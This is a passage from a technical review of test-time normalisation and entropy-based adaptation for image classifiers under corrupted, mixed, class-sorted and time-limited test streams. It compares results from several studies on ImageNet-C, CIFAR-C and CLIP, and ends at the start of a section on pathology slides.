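| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

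Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the mCE by 23 points, compared with 14.5 points for adaptation alone on the ordinary network. Adding adaptation after this training lowers the mCE by only another eight points. The benefits of augmentation and adaptation therefore seem to overlap, as Mintun and colleagues' experiment with augmented images and frozen statistics also suggested. Training with AugMix alone is an exception, since adaptation then helps nearly as much as it does on the ordinary network.

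Adaptation can also change how methods rank. ANT scores better than AugMix with frozen statistics but worse after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. Comparing one network's adapted score with another's frozen score is unfair, because the adapted network has used information from many test images.

Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28% using batches of 100 images and no training statistics. They trained their own ResNet-50 and included the four tuning corruptions in their tests, so the two-point difference from Schneider and colleagues' result may be unrelated to the adaptation.

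A later study, *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), also found a gain. It tested ResNet-50 only at the highest corruption severity, with batches of 64 images. Test-time normalisation raised the model's accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7%, so it still mislabelled more than two thirds of the images.

### How many images the method needs

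Schneider and colleagues varied both the batch size n and the pseudo-sample size N, which sets the weight of the old statistics. The table gives the mCE of the ordinary ResNet-50 for some combinations. With frozen statistics, the mCE is 76.7%.

| Images in the batch | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
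| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With a single test image and N = 1, the image supplies half of the statistics, and the network makes more errors than AlexNet. With N = 16, the image has a weight of 6%, and the mCE is five points better than with frozen statistics. A device that sees one picture at a time can therefore get more than a third of the full gain. Without the old statistics, the network needs about eight images to beat the frozen version. Most of the gain is available with 32 images.

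With 128 images and N = 128, half of the weight is on the old statistics, yet the mCE in the table is 61.6%, slightly better than the 62.2% from the whole test set. The whole test set gives almost exact target statistics. If the true target statistics were always best, as the theoretical analyses assume, the blend should not do better. The difference is small, but it gives an experimental reason to doubt that assumption even where the classes are balanced.

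Nado and colleagues tested whether an image's label had to depend on the rest of its batch. They computed normalisation statistics from the first 500 images with a given corruption and severity, then used them for all later images of that kind. Performance dropped only marginally, so the statistics evidently have to fit the corruption but don't have to come from the images being labelled.

A hospital could therefore compute new normalisation statistics once, after installing a scanner, and then freeze them, so that a patient's result would not depend on who else was examined that day. The first batch would have to be representative of later patients, as batches drawn at random from ImageNet-C automatically are of the rest of the test images. The hospital would also have to detect when its images had changed again.

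### Confidence and estimates of accuracy

Nado and colleagues mainly studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, recomputing the normalisation statistics at test time made ResNet-50 slightly less confident and more accurate at a given level of confidence. This improved calibration more than temperature scaling tuned on clean images did.

The exception was an ensemble of ten networks with averaged predictions. New statistics raised its expected calibration error on ImageNet-C, although its accuracy and Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) improved. Nado and colleagues suspect that the increase comes from the way predictions are sorted into bins to calculate the calibration error. Averaging may also have lowered the ensemble's confidence enough already, so that adaptation lowered it too far.

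The effect of the correction also depends on where in the network it is applied. On the small images of CIFAR-10-C, replacing the statistics only in the last normalisation layer made the network worse than leaving them all frozen, so the earlier layers need correcting too. Replacing them in every layer brought the covariances between channels closer to their training values but did not fully restore them, which is consistent with the algebra.

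Schneider and colleagues also tried to estimate the network's accuracy without labels, using the distance between the source and target statistics. For each family of corruptions, they fitted a line relating distance to error on the family's tuning corruption, then used it to predict the error on the other corruptions. For the frozen network, the predictions were off by about six points on average for noise and seven for digital corruptions, but by 11 for blur and weather. Such an estimate might serve as a warning, but it isn't precise enough to replace a labelled test. The user must also know which family the corruption belongs to, because the line differs between families.

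### Test sets without a common corruption

The table compares four versions of ResNet-50, using Schneider and colleagues' figures. Fixup sets a network's initial weights so that it can train without normalisation layers. The first row gives the mCE and the others ordinary error rates, all in percent. For the second row, the researchers shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together.

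| Test set | Batch norm, frozen | Batch norm, adapted | Group norm | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |

The results depend largely on whether the images in a batch all differ from the training images in the same way, as the correction requires. If each image differs in its own way, the differences largely average out, and no single correction suits them all.

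ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process, so it has no such common difference to remove. Schneider and colleagues found no gain at any batch size, although the adapted network's accuracy approached the frozen network's as batches grew. Nado and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The frozen statistics still described the images correctly and came from far more images than any test batch contains, so adapting when nothing has changed replaces good estimates with noisier ones. Calibration error still fell, from 0.085 to 0.065, which shows that better calibration does not imply better accuracy.

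On ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies, the error rate in Schneider and colleagues' tests stayed above 99%. In Nado and colleagues' tests, DenseNet-121's accuracy rose from 1.80% to 1.87%, or about five more correct pictures out of 7,500. Its calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but its average confidence was still about 30%, while it classified fewer than one picture in fifty correctly.

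On ObjectNet, where settings and positions vary from picture to picture, the gain was small and appeared only with batches of more than about 64 to 128 images. On ImageNet-R, the error fell by about four points. Networks trained with augmentation also gained, and with DeepAugment and AugMix together the error fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. The ImageNet-R pictures don't share one style, but their lack of natural textures is probably a common difference that the new statistics can correct.

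A shared style doesn't guarantee a gain, however. Yu and colleagues trained networks on pictures in one style, such as clip art, and tested them on pictures in another, such as photographs. On a dataset called DomainNet126, new statistics raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 59.0%, but results for individual pairs of styles ranged from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 2.5. On a second dataset, Office-Home, average accuracy fell from 59.8% to 59.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes of style hardly affect the means and variances. Random error from their batches of 64 may also have cancelled a small benefit, as on ImageNet-V2.

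Burns and Steinhardt's black border showed that test-time normalisation can fail even when every picture differs from the training data in the same way. The difference must also act on each channel roughly like a uniform rescaling. Noise and blur come much closer to this than borders, new backgrounds or unfamiliar objects.

### An apparent disagreement about mixed corruptions

Adaptation lowered the error by only 0.2 points when Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together. Nado and colleagues mixed five or 19 kinds of corruption at a time and reported that new statistics still outperformed the frozen ones.

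Schneider and colleagues reported the error rate, whereas Nado and colleagues presented this experiment mainly as a test of calibration, which had also improved on ImageNet-V2 while accuracy fell. Their batch sizes may have differed, since Nado and colleagues used 500 images and Schneider and colleagues do not give a batch size for this test. A mixture of five corruptions is also less varied than a mixture of all of them. The results are therefore compatible, and both groups found that mixing corruptions reduces the benefit.

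Pooled statistics could still help a little if the corruptions have something in common. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence for this. They adapted a network to each of the 15 corruptions separately by entropy minimisation and compared the directions in which its trained parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But it was close to zero for some pairs, so a step that helps with one corruption may do nothing for another. The experiment measured trained parameters in a transformer, so it can't confirm the explanation for batch statistics.

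Fan and colleagues mention a strong earlier method whose accuracy falls from 71.3% to 65.9% when the corruptions arrive mixed. Their method gives each normalisation layer several sets of trainable parameters and a small router that chooses one set for each image. They report better results than earlier methods on mixed data.

### Group normalisation as an alternative

On ImageNet-C with one corruption at a time, group normalisation is better than batch normalisation with frozen statistics but much worse than batch normalisation with new statistics. Schneider and colleagues found the same order with deeper networks. For ResNet-152, the mCE was 69.3% with frozen statistics, 65.4% with group normalisation and 58.0% with new statistics. Their explanation is that corruptions also disturb the values inside networks without batch normalisation, but these networks have no stored statistics that a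 user could easily correct.

On ObjectNet and the mixed corruptions, group normalisation does better than adapted batch normalisation. The Fixup network does about as well as group normalisation on both sets, although it computes no statistics. Group normalisation's advantage therefore can't come mainly from computing statistics for each picture separately, even though this lets it handle a different shift in each. Schneider and colleagues trained the group-normalised and Fixup networks themselves and downloaded the batch-normalised one, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

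The advantage over frozen batch normalisation may also depend on the data. In Nado and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, a Fixup network lost accuracy about as quickly as a batch-normalised network with frozen statistics. A developer who expects to classify unpredictable images one at a time has some reason to consider group normalisation, but these experiments don't show that it is more reliable in general.

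### Networks with large-scale pre-training

The benefit can disappear when a network is pre-trained on a very large image collection. Schneider and colleagues compared ResNeXt-101 models with and without pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The table gives the mCE in percent.

| Network and training | Frozen statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
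| Same size, Instagram pre-training | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger version, Instagram pre-training | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The pre-trained network is already better before adaptation than the ordinary one is after it. New statistics don't improve the pre-trained network, and they make its larger version worse. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation hurt Noisy Student, an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images. They suspect that many of these images resembled corrupted ones, so the frozen statistics already suited ImageNet-C. Neither study tested this directly, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that web collections contain many blurred and compressed pictures.

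The amount of data may not be the whole explanation. Schneider and colleagues also tested three networks from SimCLRv2, a method that first trains on ImageNet without its labels. Adaptation lowered the mCE from 72.4% to 68.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 66.6% to 65.1% for the ResNet-101, but raised it from 63.7% to 64.2% for the ResNet-152. These networks were not trained on billions of web pictures, but SimCLRv2 blurs its training pictures and distorts their colours, which may have made the frozen statistics fit the corruptions better.

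A developer therefore can't assume that a gain measured on an ordinary ResNet-50 applies to a pre-trained network, even one with batch normalisation. If exposure during pre-training explains the difference, new statistics could still help such a network with images that are rare on the web, but the ImageNet-C results cannot show whether they do.

### Transformers and CLIP

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which usually use layer normalisation and so have no frozen statistics to replace. Danda and colleagues therefore consider test-time normalisation, and several methods built on it, unsuitable for transformers. Their own clean-up network works with either type of classifier, and they tested it on three datasets of small corrupted images.

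A more common substitute trains the weights γ and β of the normalisation layers at test time. Tent, the best-known method of this kind, minimises entropy. For predicted probabilities p₁ … p_K, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

Entropy is high when the network spreads probability evenly across the classes and low when it assigns most of the probability to one class. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. After each batch, Tent adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy.

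Yu and colleagues applied such methods to the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 31.6%, almost the same as ResNet-50's after test-time normalisation. Tent raised it to 51.1%. EATA and SAR, which ignore images the network is very uncertain about, raised it to 64.8% and 63.3%. These results contradict Danda and colleagues' suggestion that most existing methods, including Tent and SAR, work only with convolutional networks.

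Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some corruptions falls to very low levels. Tent lowered accuracy on frost from 26.6% to 20.0% while improving it on all the other corruptions. When Yu and colleagues ran Tent over the data ten times, average accuracy rose to 53.2%, but accuracy fell to 0.9% on snow and 0.5% on frost. A network can reduce its entropy by confidently giving the same wrong label to many pictures, and an operator without labels would see only the increase in confidence.

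CLIP models classify a picture by turning it and a short text for each class into vectors, then choosing the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 ways of adapting a CLIP model built on ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in percent for a few of them. The natural sets are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (a collection of drawings).

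| Method | What it trains | Natural sets, average | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| Tent | normalisation layers | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| SAR | normalisation layers | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 57.9 | 35.0 |
| TPS | shifts of the class vectors | 63.0 | 27.4 |

Adapting the normalisation layers helps with corruptions but does little for natural shifts, much as in the 2020 experiments on convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues connect this to Burns and Steinhardt's conclusion that feature alignment works best for changes in local image statistics. TPS, which moves the class vectors without changing the image network, helps more with natural shifts than with corruptions. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which kind of shift the user expects.

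DeYO, which also selects the pictures it learns from, raises accuracy by 9.5 points. Even with this gain, the model's accuracy under corruption is only about half of the 66.7% it reaches on ordinary ImageNet pictures without adaptation. CLIP learned from a very large web collection, so pre-training on web images does not always remove the need for adaptation. However, these methods train weights, so the result does not show that replacing normalisation statistics would have helped the Instagram-trained networks.

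Training at test time also takes more computing resources than recomputing averages. In Huang and colleagues' tests, BATCLIP, which adapts both the image and text parts of CLIP, needed 8.5 gigabytes of memory, while the unadapted model needed less than 1 gigabyte. Errors can also build up. When the researchers never reset TPT, a method that trains the text prompt, its accuracy was good for the first 500 images but fell below 10% within about 2,000 and ended near 3%.

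Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, describe two main risks of continuous adaptation: a network may reinforce its own mistakes or forget what it learned in training. Test-time normalisation that computes separate statistics for each batch avoids both, because it leaves the weights unchanged and carries nothing over to the next batch.

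## Simulated deployment: small batches, ordered data and changing class proportions

The 2020 experiments mostly gave the network large, shuffled batches of pictures that all had the same corruption. A camera in use delivers pictures in the order they occur, perhaps one at a time, and its user may need an answer quickly. Researchers imitate these conditions by reordering the pictures in an existing test set or limiting how many the network receives at once. Most of the experiments below use the highest corruption severity in ImageNet-C or in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are similar benchmarks with smaller photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions are still synthetic, but the pictures arrive more as they would in real use.

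### Turning a test set into a stream

The simplest way to make an unrealistically uniform test set vary over time is to sort it by class, so that the network sees all the aeroplanes, then all the cars. A gentler method divides the stream into stretches and draws the class proportions of each stretch from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into parts and has a parameter that sets how unequal the parts tend to be. The corruptions can follow one another, change gradually or appear together in one batch.

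Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UniTTA*, generate many kinds of stream with a single rule. If the current picture belongs to class i, the next one belongs to the same class with probability αᵢ, and to each of the other n − 1 classes with probability (1 − αᵢ) / (n − 1). Setting αᵢ to 1/n gives a shuffled stream, while values near 1 give long runs of one class, with an average length of 1 / (1 − αᵢ) pictures. Du and colleagues use 0.95, so a run lasts 20 pictures on average and a batch of 64 contains about four runs. A second rule of the same form chooses the corruption. The probability of keeping the current corruption is usually 0.85, so it changes about every seven pictures.

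The rule also controls how common each class is. In the long run, the share πᵢ of each class satisfies

(1 − α₁)π₁ = (1 − α₂)π₂ = … = (1 − αₙ)πₙ.

If the most common class has α = 0.95 and should appear ten times as often as the rarest, the rarest class must have 1 − α = 0.5. Its runs then last two pictures on average.

Classes can arrive shuffled, in runs, or one complete class after another, and in equal or unequal proportions. Combining these six class settings with six corruption settings gives 36 scenarios. Du and colleagues tested 24 of them and left out those with one complete class after another, which they consider rare in practice.

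### Small batches and single images

*TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at different batch sizes. The table gives error rates in percent. The fixed blend is Schneider and colleagues' mixture of old and new statistics, which gives the batch a weight of 33% at 64 pictures and 6% for a single picture.

| Pictures in the batch | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
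| Frozen statistics | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Test-time normalisation | 74.2 | 76.8 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 99.9 |
| Fixed blend | 77.9 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| TTN | 72.2 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 88.5 |
| Tent | 66.6 | 72.6 | 93.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

When a batch contains only one image, a network using plain test-time normalisation does no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. It subtracts each channel's average over that image, so the channel's average becomes zero whatever the image shows. This removes information about how strongly a pattern appears overall, which often identifies the object.

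The smallest batch size at which adaptation helps depends on how bad the frozen statistics are. The frozen error here is 93%, compared with about 82% in other studies of ResNet-50 on the same corruptions, so the table probably overstates the benefit of adaptation at small batch sizes. On CIFAR-10-C, where the frozen network's error was only 18.3%, test-time normalisation lowered it to 17.1% with batches of 16 images but raised it to 26.3% with batches of four.

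Blending is the usual repair, but one weight for the whole network is crude. Lim and colleagues give every channel its own weight α and normalise with

μ̃ = αμ + (1 − α)μₛ
σ̃² = ασ² + (1 − α)σₛ² + α(1 − α)(μ − μₛ)²,

where μ and σ² come from the batch, and μₛ and σₛ² are the frozen statistics. The last term adds the variance that arises because the two means differ. The weights are set before deployment in two steps:

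1. For each channel, compare the training gradients of γ and β on a clean picture with those on an altered copy. Where the gradients differ more, the channel starts with a larger α.
2. Train the α values on altered, labelled training pictures, with a penalty for moving far from their starting values. Everything else in the network stays fixed.

The learned weights are large in the early layers and small in the deep ones. This fits the idea that early layers respond more to how a picture looks and later layers more to what it contains.

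TTN is the best of the three normalisation methods at every batch size in the table, but with single pictures from CIFAR-100-C its error was 57.7%, against 46.8% for the frozen network and 44.0% for the fixed blend. It also needs extra training on labelled source data, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier is unlikely to have. Its weights stay the same in use, whether the shift is large or small.

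Street scenes provide some evidence beyond synthetic corruptions. Lim and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of driving photographs from one collection, then tested it on other collections, two images at a time. On the Mapillary collection, plain test-time normalisation lowered the score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) from 54.4 to 47.6, while TTN raised it to 56.9.

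### Streams sorted by class

Lim and colleagues also sorted CIFAR-10-C by class. Each class has 1,000 pictures per corruption, so nearly every batch contained a single class. The table gives error rates in percent for the same network. With frozen statistics, its error is 18.3% regardless of the order of the pictures.

| Pictures in the batch | 200 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time normalisation, shuffled | 14.5 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 90.0 |
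| Test-time normalisation, sorted | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| TTN, shuffled | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| TTN, sorted | 35.8 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 28.6 | 18.0 |

At the largest batch size, sorting the same pictures raises the error of plain test-time normalisation from 14.5% to 77.6%. TTN is much less affected, but it is still far worse than leaving the network unchanged, and its error on sorted data grows with the batch size. Lim and colleagues attribute this growth to larger batches having more extremely skewed statistics. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sorted batch of four is just as one-sided as a sorted batch of 200.

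A short calculation suggests another reason. Suppose a picture's average in some channel differs from the frozen mean by c + e, where c is common to the class and e is peculiar to the picture. If ē is the average of e over a batch from that class, subtracting the blended mean leaves

(c + e) − α(c + ē) = (1 − α)c + e − αē.

With one picture, ē equals e, so both parts shrink by the same factor and the class stands out as clearly as before. In a large batch, ē is close to zero, so only the class part shrinks. The average weight in Lim and colleagues' network was about 0.4, which would shrink the class part by about 40% and leave the differences between individual pictures unchanged.

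Plain test-time normalisation has α = 1, which makes the class part vanish at every batch size. This is consistent with the error, which barely changes between batches of 2 and 200 pictures. The calculation ignores the variances and the arrangement of values within each picture, and these probably explain why the network still does better than chance.

### Runs, mixtures and unequal classes

Complete sorting is an extreme case. Du and colleagues tested the milder case of runs of about 20 pictures, with batches of 32 for ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50 in four of their scenarios, all with equally common classes. The last three columns show results for proposed repairs.

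| Stream | Frozen | Test-time normalisation | Tent | Class-balanced statistics | Balanced by class and corruption | Full UniTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time, classes shuffled | 82.0 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| Corruptions mixed, classes shuffled | 82.1 | 82.9 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| One corruption at a time, classes in runs | 81.9 | 93.8 | 98.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 70.3 |
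| Corruptions mixed, classes in runs | 82.1 | 95.1 | 99.3 | 87.0 | 79.5 | 66.8 |

Plain test-time normalisation beats the frozen network only in the standard laboratory test (first row). Mixing the corruptions removes the benefit, much as Schneider and colleagues found. Runs do more damage than mixing, even though the individual pictures are unchanged.

Averaged over all 24 scenarios, test-time normalisation had a higher error than the frozen network on ImageNet-C (84.7% against 81.7%) and CIFAR-100-C (57.7% against 46.0%), but a lower error on CIFAR-10-C (39.8% against 41.4%). These averages are a poor guide to any particular installation, since half of the scenarios have runs and nobody knows how common such streams are in practice.

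Class imbalance affected error less than the order of the data did. When one class in a shuffled CIFAR-10-C stream was ten times as common as the rarest, the error of test-time normalisation rose from 21.0% to 26.2%, still well below the frozen network's 42.5%. On ImageNet-C, it fell slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. However, an overall error rate gives most weight to the common classes, so it can hide a steep rise in false alarms like the one calculated for the hospital with few tumours. The ten-to-one ratio is also much smaller than the hundred-to-one ratio for cancer surveillance in RARE25.

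When the classes came in runs, making some classes rarer than others lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 49.4% to 41.5%. This is probably a side effect of the rule used to generate the sequence, which gives rarer classes shorter runs, so each batch is better mixed.

Results also differ on how much mixing corruptions raises error. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing raised the error of test-time normalisation from 21.0% to 34.2% in Du and colleagues' tests, but only from 14.5% to 15.0% in Lim and colleagues'. Lim and colleagues used a network from the AugMix work with a frozen error of 18%, compared with 43% for Du and colleagues' network. Training with AugMix probably makes the channel statistics vary less between corruptions, so pooling them raises error less.

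### Class-balanced statistics

If skewed batches cause the problem, one fix is to compute the mean separately for each class and then average the class means with equal weight. In the tumour example, the class means of −1 and +1 average to 0 whatever the proportion of tumours. Computing class means requires labels, so the methods use the network's predictions in their place.

Du and colleagues extend the idea to mixed corruptions. Their normalisation passes each picture through the network three times:

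1. The first pass uses statistics pooled over everything seen so far and produces a provisional label.
2. The second pass updates the statistics for that class. At one chosen layer, it also compares the picture's own mean and variance with those stored for each group of similar pictures. The picture joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if it is closer to the original training statistics than to any group.
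3. The third pass normalises with the statistics of the picture's group, averaged over classes, and produces the final label.

In the table, balancing by class alone lowers the error from 93.8% to 76.6% when classes come in runs and there is one corruption at a time. With mixed corruptions, it leaves the error above the frozen network's, whether the classes are shuffled or come in runs. Adding the groups brings the error below the frozen network's in all four rows. Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results for this component are identical to two decimals for shuffled streams and runs. That looks like a copying error, so the ImageNet-C figures are the better evidence.

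The full UniTTA method also makes a change unrelated to normalisation. It averages each picture's final features with those of the previous picture, and uses the result if that makes the network more confident. When neighbouring pictures usually share a class, this combines features from objects of the same kind, and the error falls to 66.8% in the hardest row. On a shuffled stream it combines features from unrelated objects, and with one corruption at a time the full method is nearly nine points worse than plain test-time normalisation. It may suit video, but an operator would have to know that pictures of the same class tend to arrive together. In a screening clinic, where the next picture may belong to a different patient, using features from the previous one would be hard to justify.

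### Tent and entropy minimisation

Tent builds on test-time normalisation. It first normalises every layer with the batch's own statistics, then adjusts γ and β to lower the average entropy H of the batch's predictions. The next batch starts from the adjusted γ and β.

The case of two classes shows what the adjustment does. Write p for the probability of the first class and z = log(p / (1 − p)) for the network's score. The direction that lowers entropy is then

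−dH/dz = z p(1 − p).

This has the same sign as z, so every step pushes the score further towards the current prediction. The loss does not depend on whether that prediction is right. Because all pictures share the same γ and β, some doubtful predictions in a batch can improve when many of the others are right, or get worse when many are wrong.

Test-time normalisation is a good place to begin. In *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), a frozen ResNet-50 had 18.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and test-time normalisation raised this to 31.7%. Tent, starting from those better predictions, reached 42.9%.

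Tent also starts from batch statistics, so it has all their weaknesses. In Lim and colleagues' table, it is the best method with batches of 64 images but does worse than the frozen network with batches of four. In Du and colleagues' table, its error is about 99% when images arrive in runs of a single class.

Tent can also fail on a long stream, even when the order is favourable. When Du and colleagues ran it through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in succession, with shuffled classes and no resets, its error was 81.1%, compared with 46.4% for the frozen network and 36.2% for test-time normalisation alone. With Tent, unlike plain test-time normalisation, the effects of each mistake carry over to later batches.

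In a similar test by Lim and colleagues, Tent's error was only 37.9%. Their network was different, though about equally accurate with frozen statistics. They also cut the learning rate (the size of each step) to a tenth of its usual value to prevent mistakes from building up, and updated the weights only once every 200 images. These precautions probably account for much of the lower error.

### Choosing settings without labels

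An operator has no labelled target images to show that a smaller step is needed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues made this one of their main criticisms in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which compared ten methods under varied shifts. A researcher can try several learning rates and report the best one, but choosing it requires labels that the method is supposed to do without. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the starting network, and that under some shifts none of the methods they tried worked.

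Later experiments support the second point. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested SHOT, a method that groups pictures by their internal features and trains the network using the groups as provisional labels. On Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C, a vision transformer's accuracy with SHOT fell from 80% to 72% when the number of pictures for adaptation doubled from 4,096 to 8,192. A ResNet-26's accuracy did not fall as the number of pictures grew. Without labels, an operator would have no obvious way to tell which network was losing accuracy.

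Using default settings avoids the misuse of labels, but the defaults may not suit a particular method or stream. Both Du and colleagues and Sreeram and colleagues used them, so some methods that failed in their tests might do better with careful tuning. It is unclear whether anyone could do that tuning in the field.

### SAR, resets and other kinds of normalisation

SAR is a 2023 method designed for irregular streams. It ignores images with very uncertain predictions and looks for values of the trained weights around which the entropy stays low, so that one bad update should do less damage. This takes extra computation. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests, SAR needed 195 milliseconds per batch, twice as long as Tent. With no time limit, it was slightly more accurate than Tent (44.1% against 42.9%), but these tests used shuffled streams, which are not what SAR was designed for.

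Another repair is to reset the network to its original weights from time to time. Many laboratory tests do this at the start of each corruption, but as Lim and colleagues point out, nobody knows exactly when the data have changed in deployment. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reset the network at regular intervals and tested it over long periods on continuously changing corruptions. This simple method was a strong baseline against much more elaborate ones.

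Resetting the model discards useful adaptation along with harmful adaptation, and someone has to choose the reset interval without labels. A reset also does not help when a batch contains a single class, because the skewed statistics come from the current images and return with the next batch.

Group and layer normalisation avoid that problem because their statistics don't depend on the other images in the batch. But replacing the normalisation layers of a trained network generally means retraining it, so the choice has to be made early. Group normalisation also did worse than batch normalisation with new statistics on ordinary ImageNet-C. A network with layer normalisation can still get worse once its weights start to change, as SHOT's decline on the vision transformer shows.

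### Few pictures and small devices

Phones and security cameras may not have the memory or battery power to adapt a network continuously. Danilowski and colleagues therefore adapted a network once, on a limited set of pictures, then froze it and measured its accuracy on 10,000 pictures with the same corruption. They tested Tent, SAR, SHOT and two other methods, but not plain test-time normalisation.

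Under Gaussian noise, a ResNet-26 had an accuracy of 26.9% before adaptation. Tent and SAR brought no improvement with 512 images or fewer, and Tent reached 46% with 8,192. SHOT reached 37% with 128 images and about 74% with 8,192. Most studies test on the same images they use for adaptation, which would have put SHOT's accuracy with 128 images at 45%. Small studies that do this may therefore overstate a device's later accuracy.

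Adapting to only some of the classes was less of a problem than the results for sorted streams might suggest. After adapting to noisy pictures from two of the ten classes, SHOT classified pictures from all ten with 57% accuracy. It had about 1,900 pictures to learn from, and the final test used fixed normalisation statistics, which the test batches could not skew.

Adapting to varied corruptions was harder. When the adaptation set contained several kinds of corruption, none of the five methods clearly improved on the original network, and SHOT was often worse. When three corruptions, such as frost, fog and snow, affected the same image, SHOT's accuracy was 39%, compared with 80% for single corruptions.

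On a Raspberry Pi, SHOT raised peak memory use by only 8%. For this small network, a shortage of suitable images seems to have been a bigger problem than memory.

### Charging for time

Most tests wait for a method to finish before they supply the next batch. Sreeram and colleagues ran the clock instead. In their strictest test, a new batch of 64 pictures arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the frozen ResNet-50 can label them on their graphics card. If the network is still busy adapting, it misses batches, and every missed picture counts as wrong. The score is therefore

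share of batches labelled × accuracy on those batches.

The table gives the results on ImageNet-C. CMF, which also trains weights, was the most accurate of the nine methods tested when time was unlimited.

| Method | Time per batch, ms | Accuracy without time limit, % | Batches labelled in time, % | Score with time limit, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen statistics | 38.7 | 18.2 | 100 | 18.2 |
| Test-time normalisation | 41.1 | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
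| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

Test-time normalisation takes hardly any extra time and keeps almost all of its accuracy. All six tested methods that train weights miss more than half of the batches, and only one, ETA, still scores slightly above the frozen network (18.7%). Du and colleagues' repair was not in this comparison, but it needs three passes per image, so it would presumably miss about two in three batches.

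The result depends on how busy the system is. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of shop cameras that each record 30 frames a second. At full load, one processor could serve about 53 of them. With 13 cameras, it has four times as long to process each batch, and the methods rank almost the same as they do without a time limit. A hospital department that reads its scans overnight has little reason to reject Tent or CMF for being slow.

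A second test allowed each method one second of extra computing per corruption, after which the network had to continue without adapting. Test-time normalisation stayed within this limit throughout the stream and kept its accuracy of 31.7%. Tent used up the second after about 2% of the batches, and its accuracy then dropped to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues found that most of the methods that train weights had not gathered reliable statistics by the time they stopped. A version of SHOT that keeps the source statistics still had an accuracy of 32.2%. Interrupting adaptation can therefore leave a network far less accurate than it was at the start, unless the developer has planned for the interruption.

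Even on these shuffled streams, test-time normalisation did not help with every corruption. On defocus blur, accuracy was 15.1% with test-time normalisation and 17.9% with frozen statistics. A department whose main image fault is poor focus could lose accuracy by switching it on, and the average over 15 corruptions would not show this.

These tests measure time from when a full batch is ready, so they exclude the time needed to collect its 64 pictures. One of the shop cameras fills a batch in about two seconds. A clinic that takes one picture every ten minutes would need nearly 11 hours, so it would have to use very small batches or statistics from earlier patients.

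## Retrospective tests on pathology slides from other hospitals

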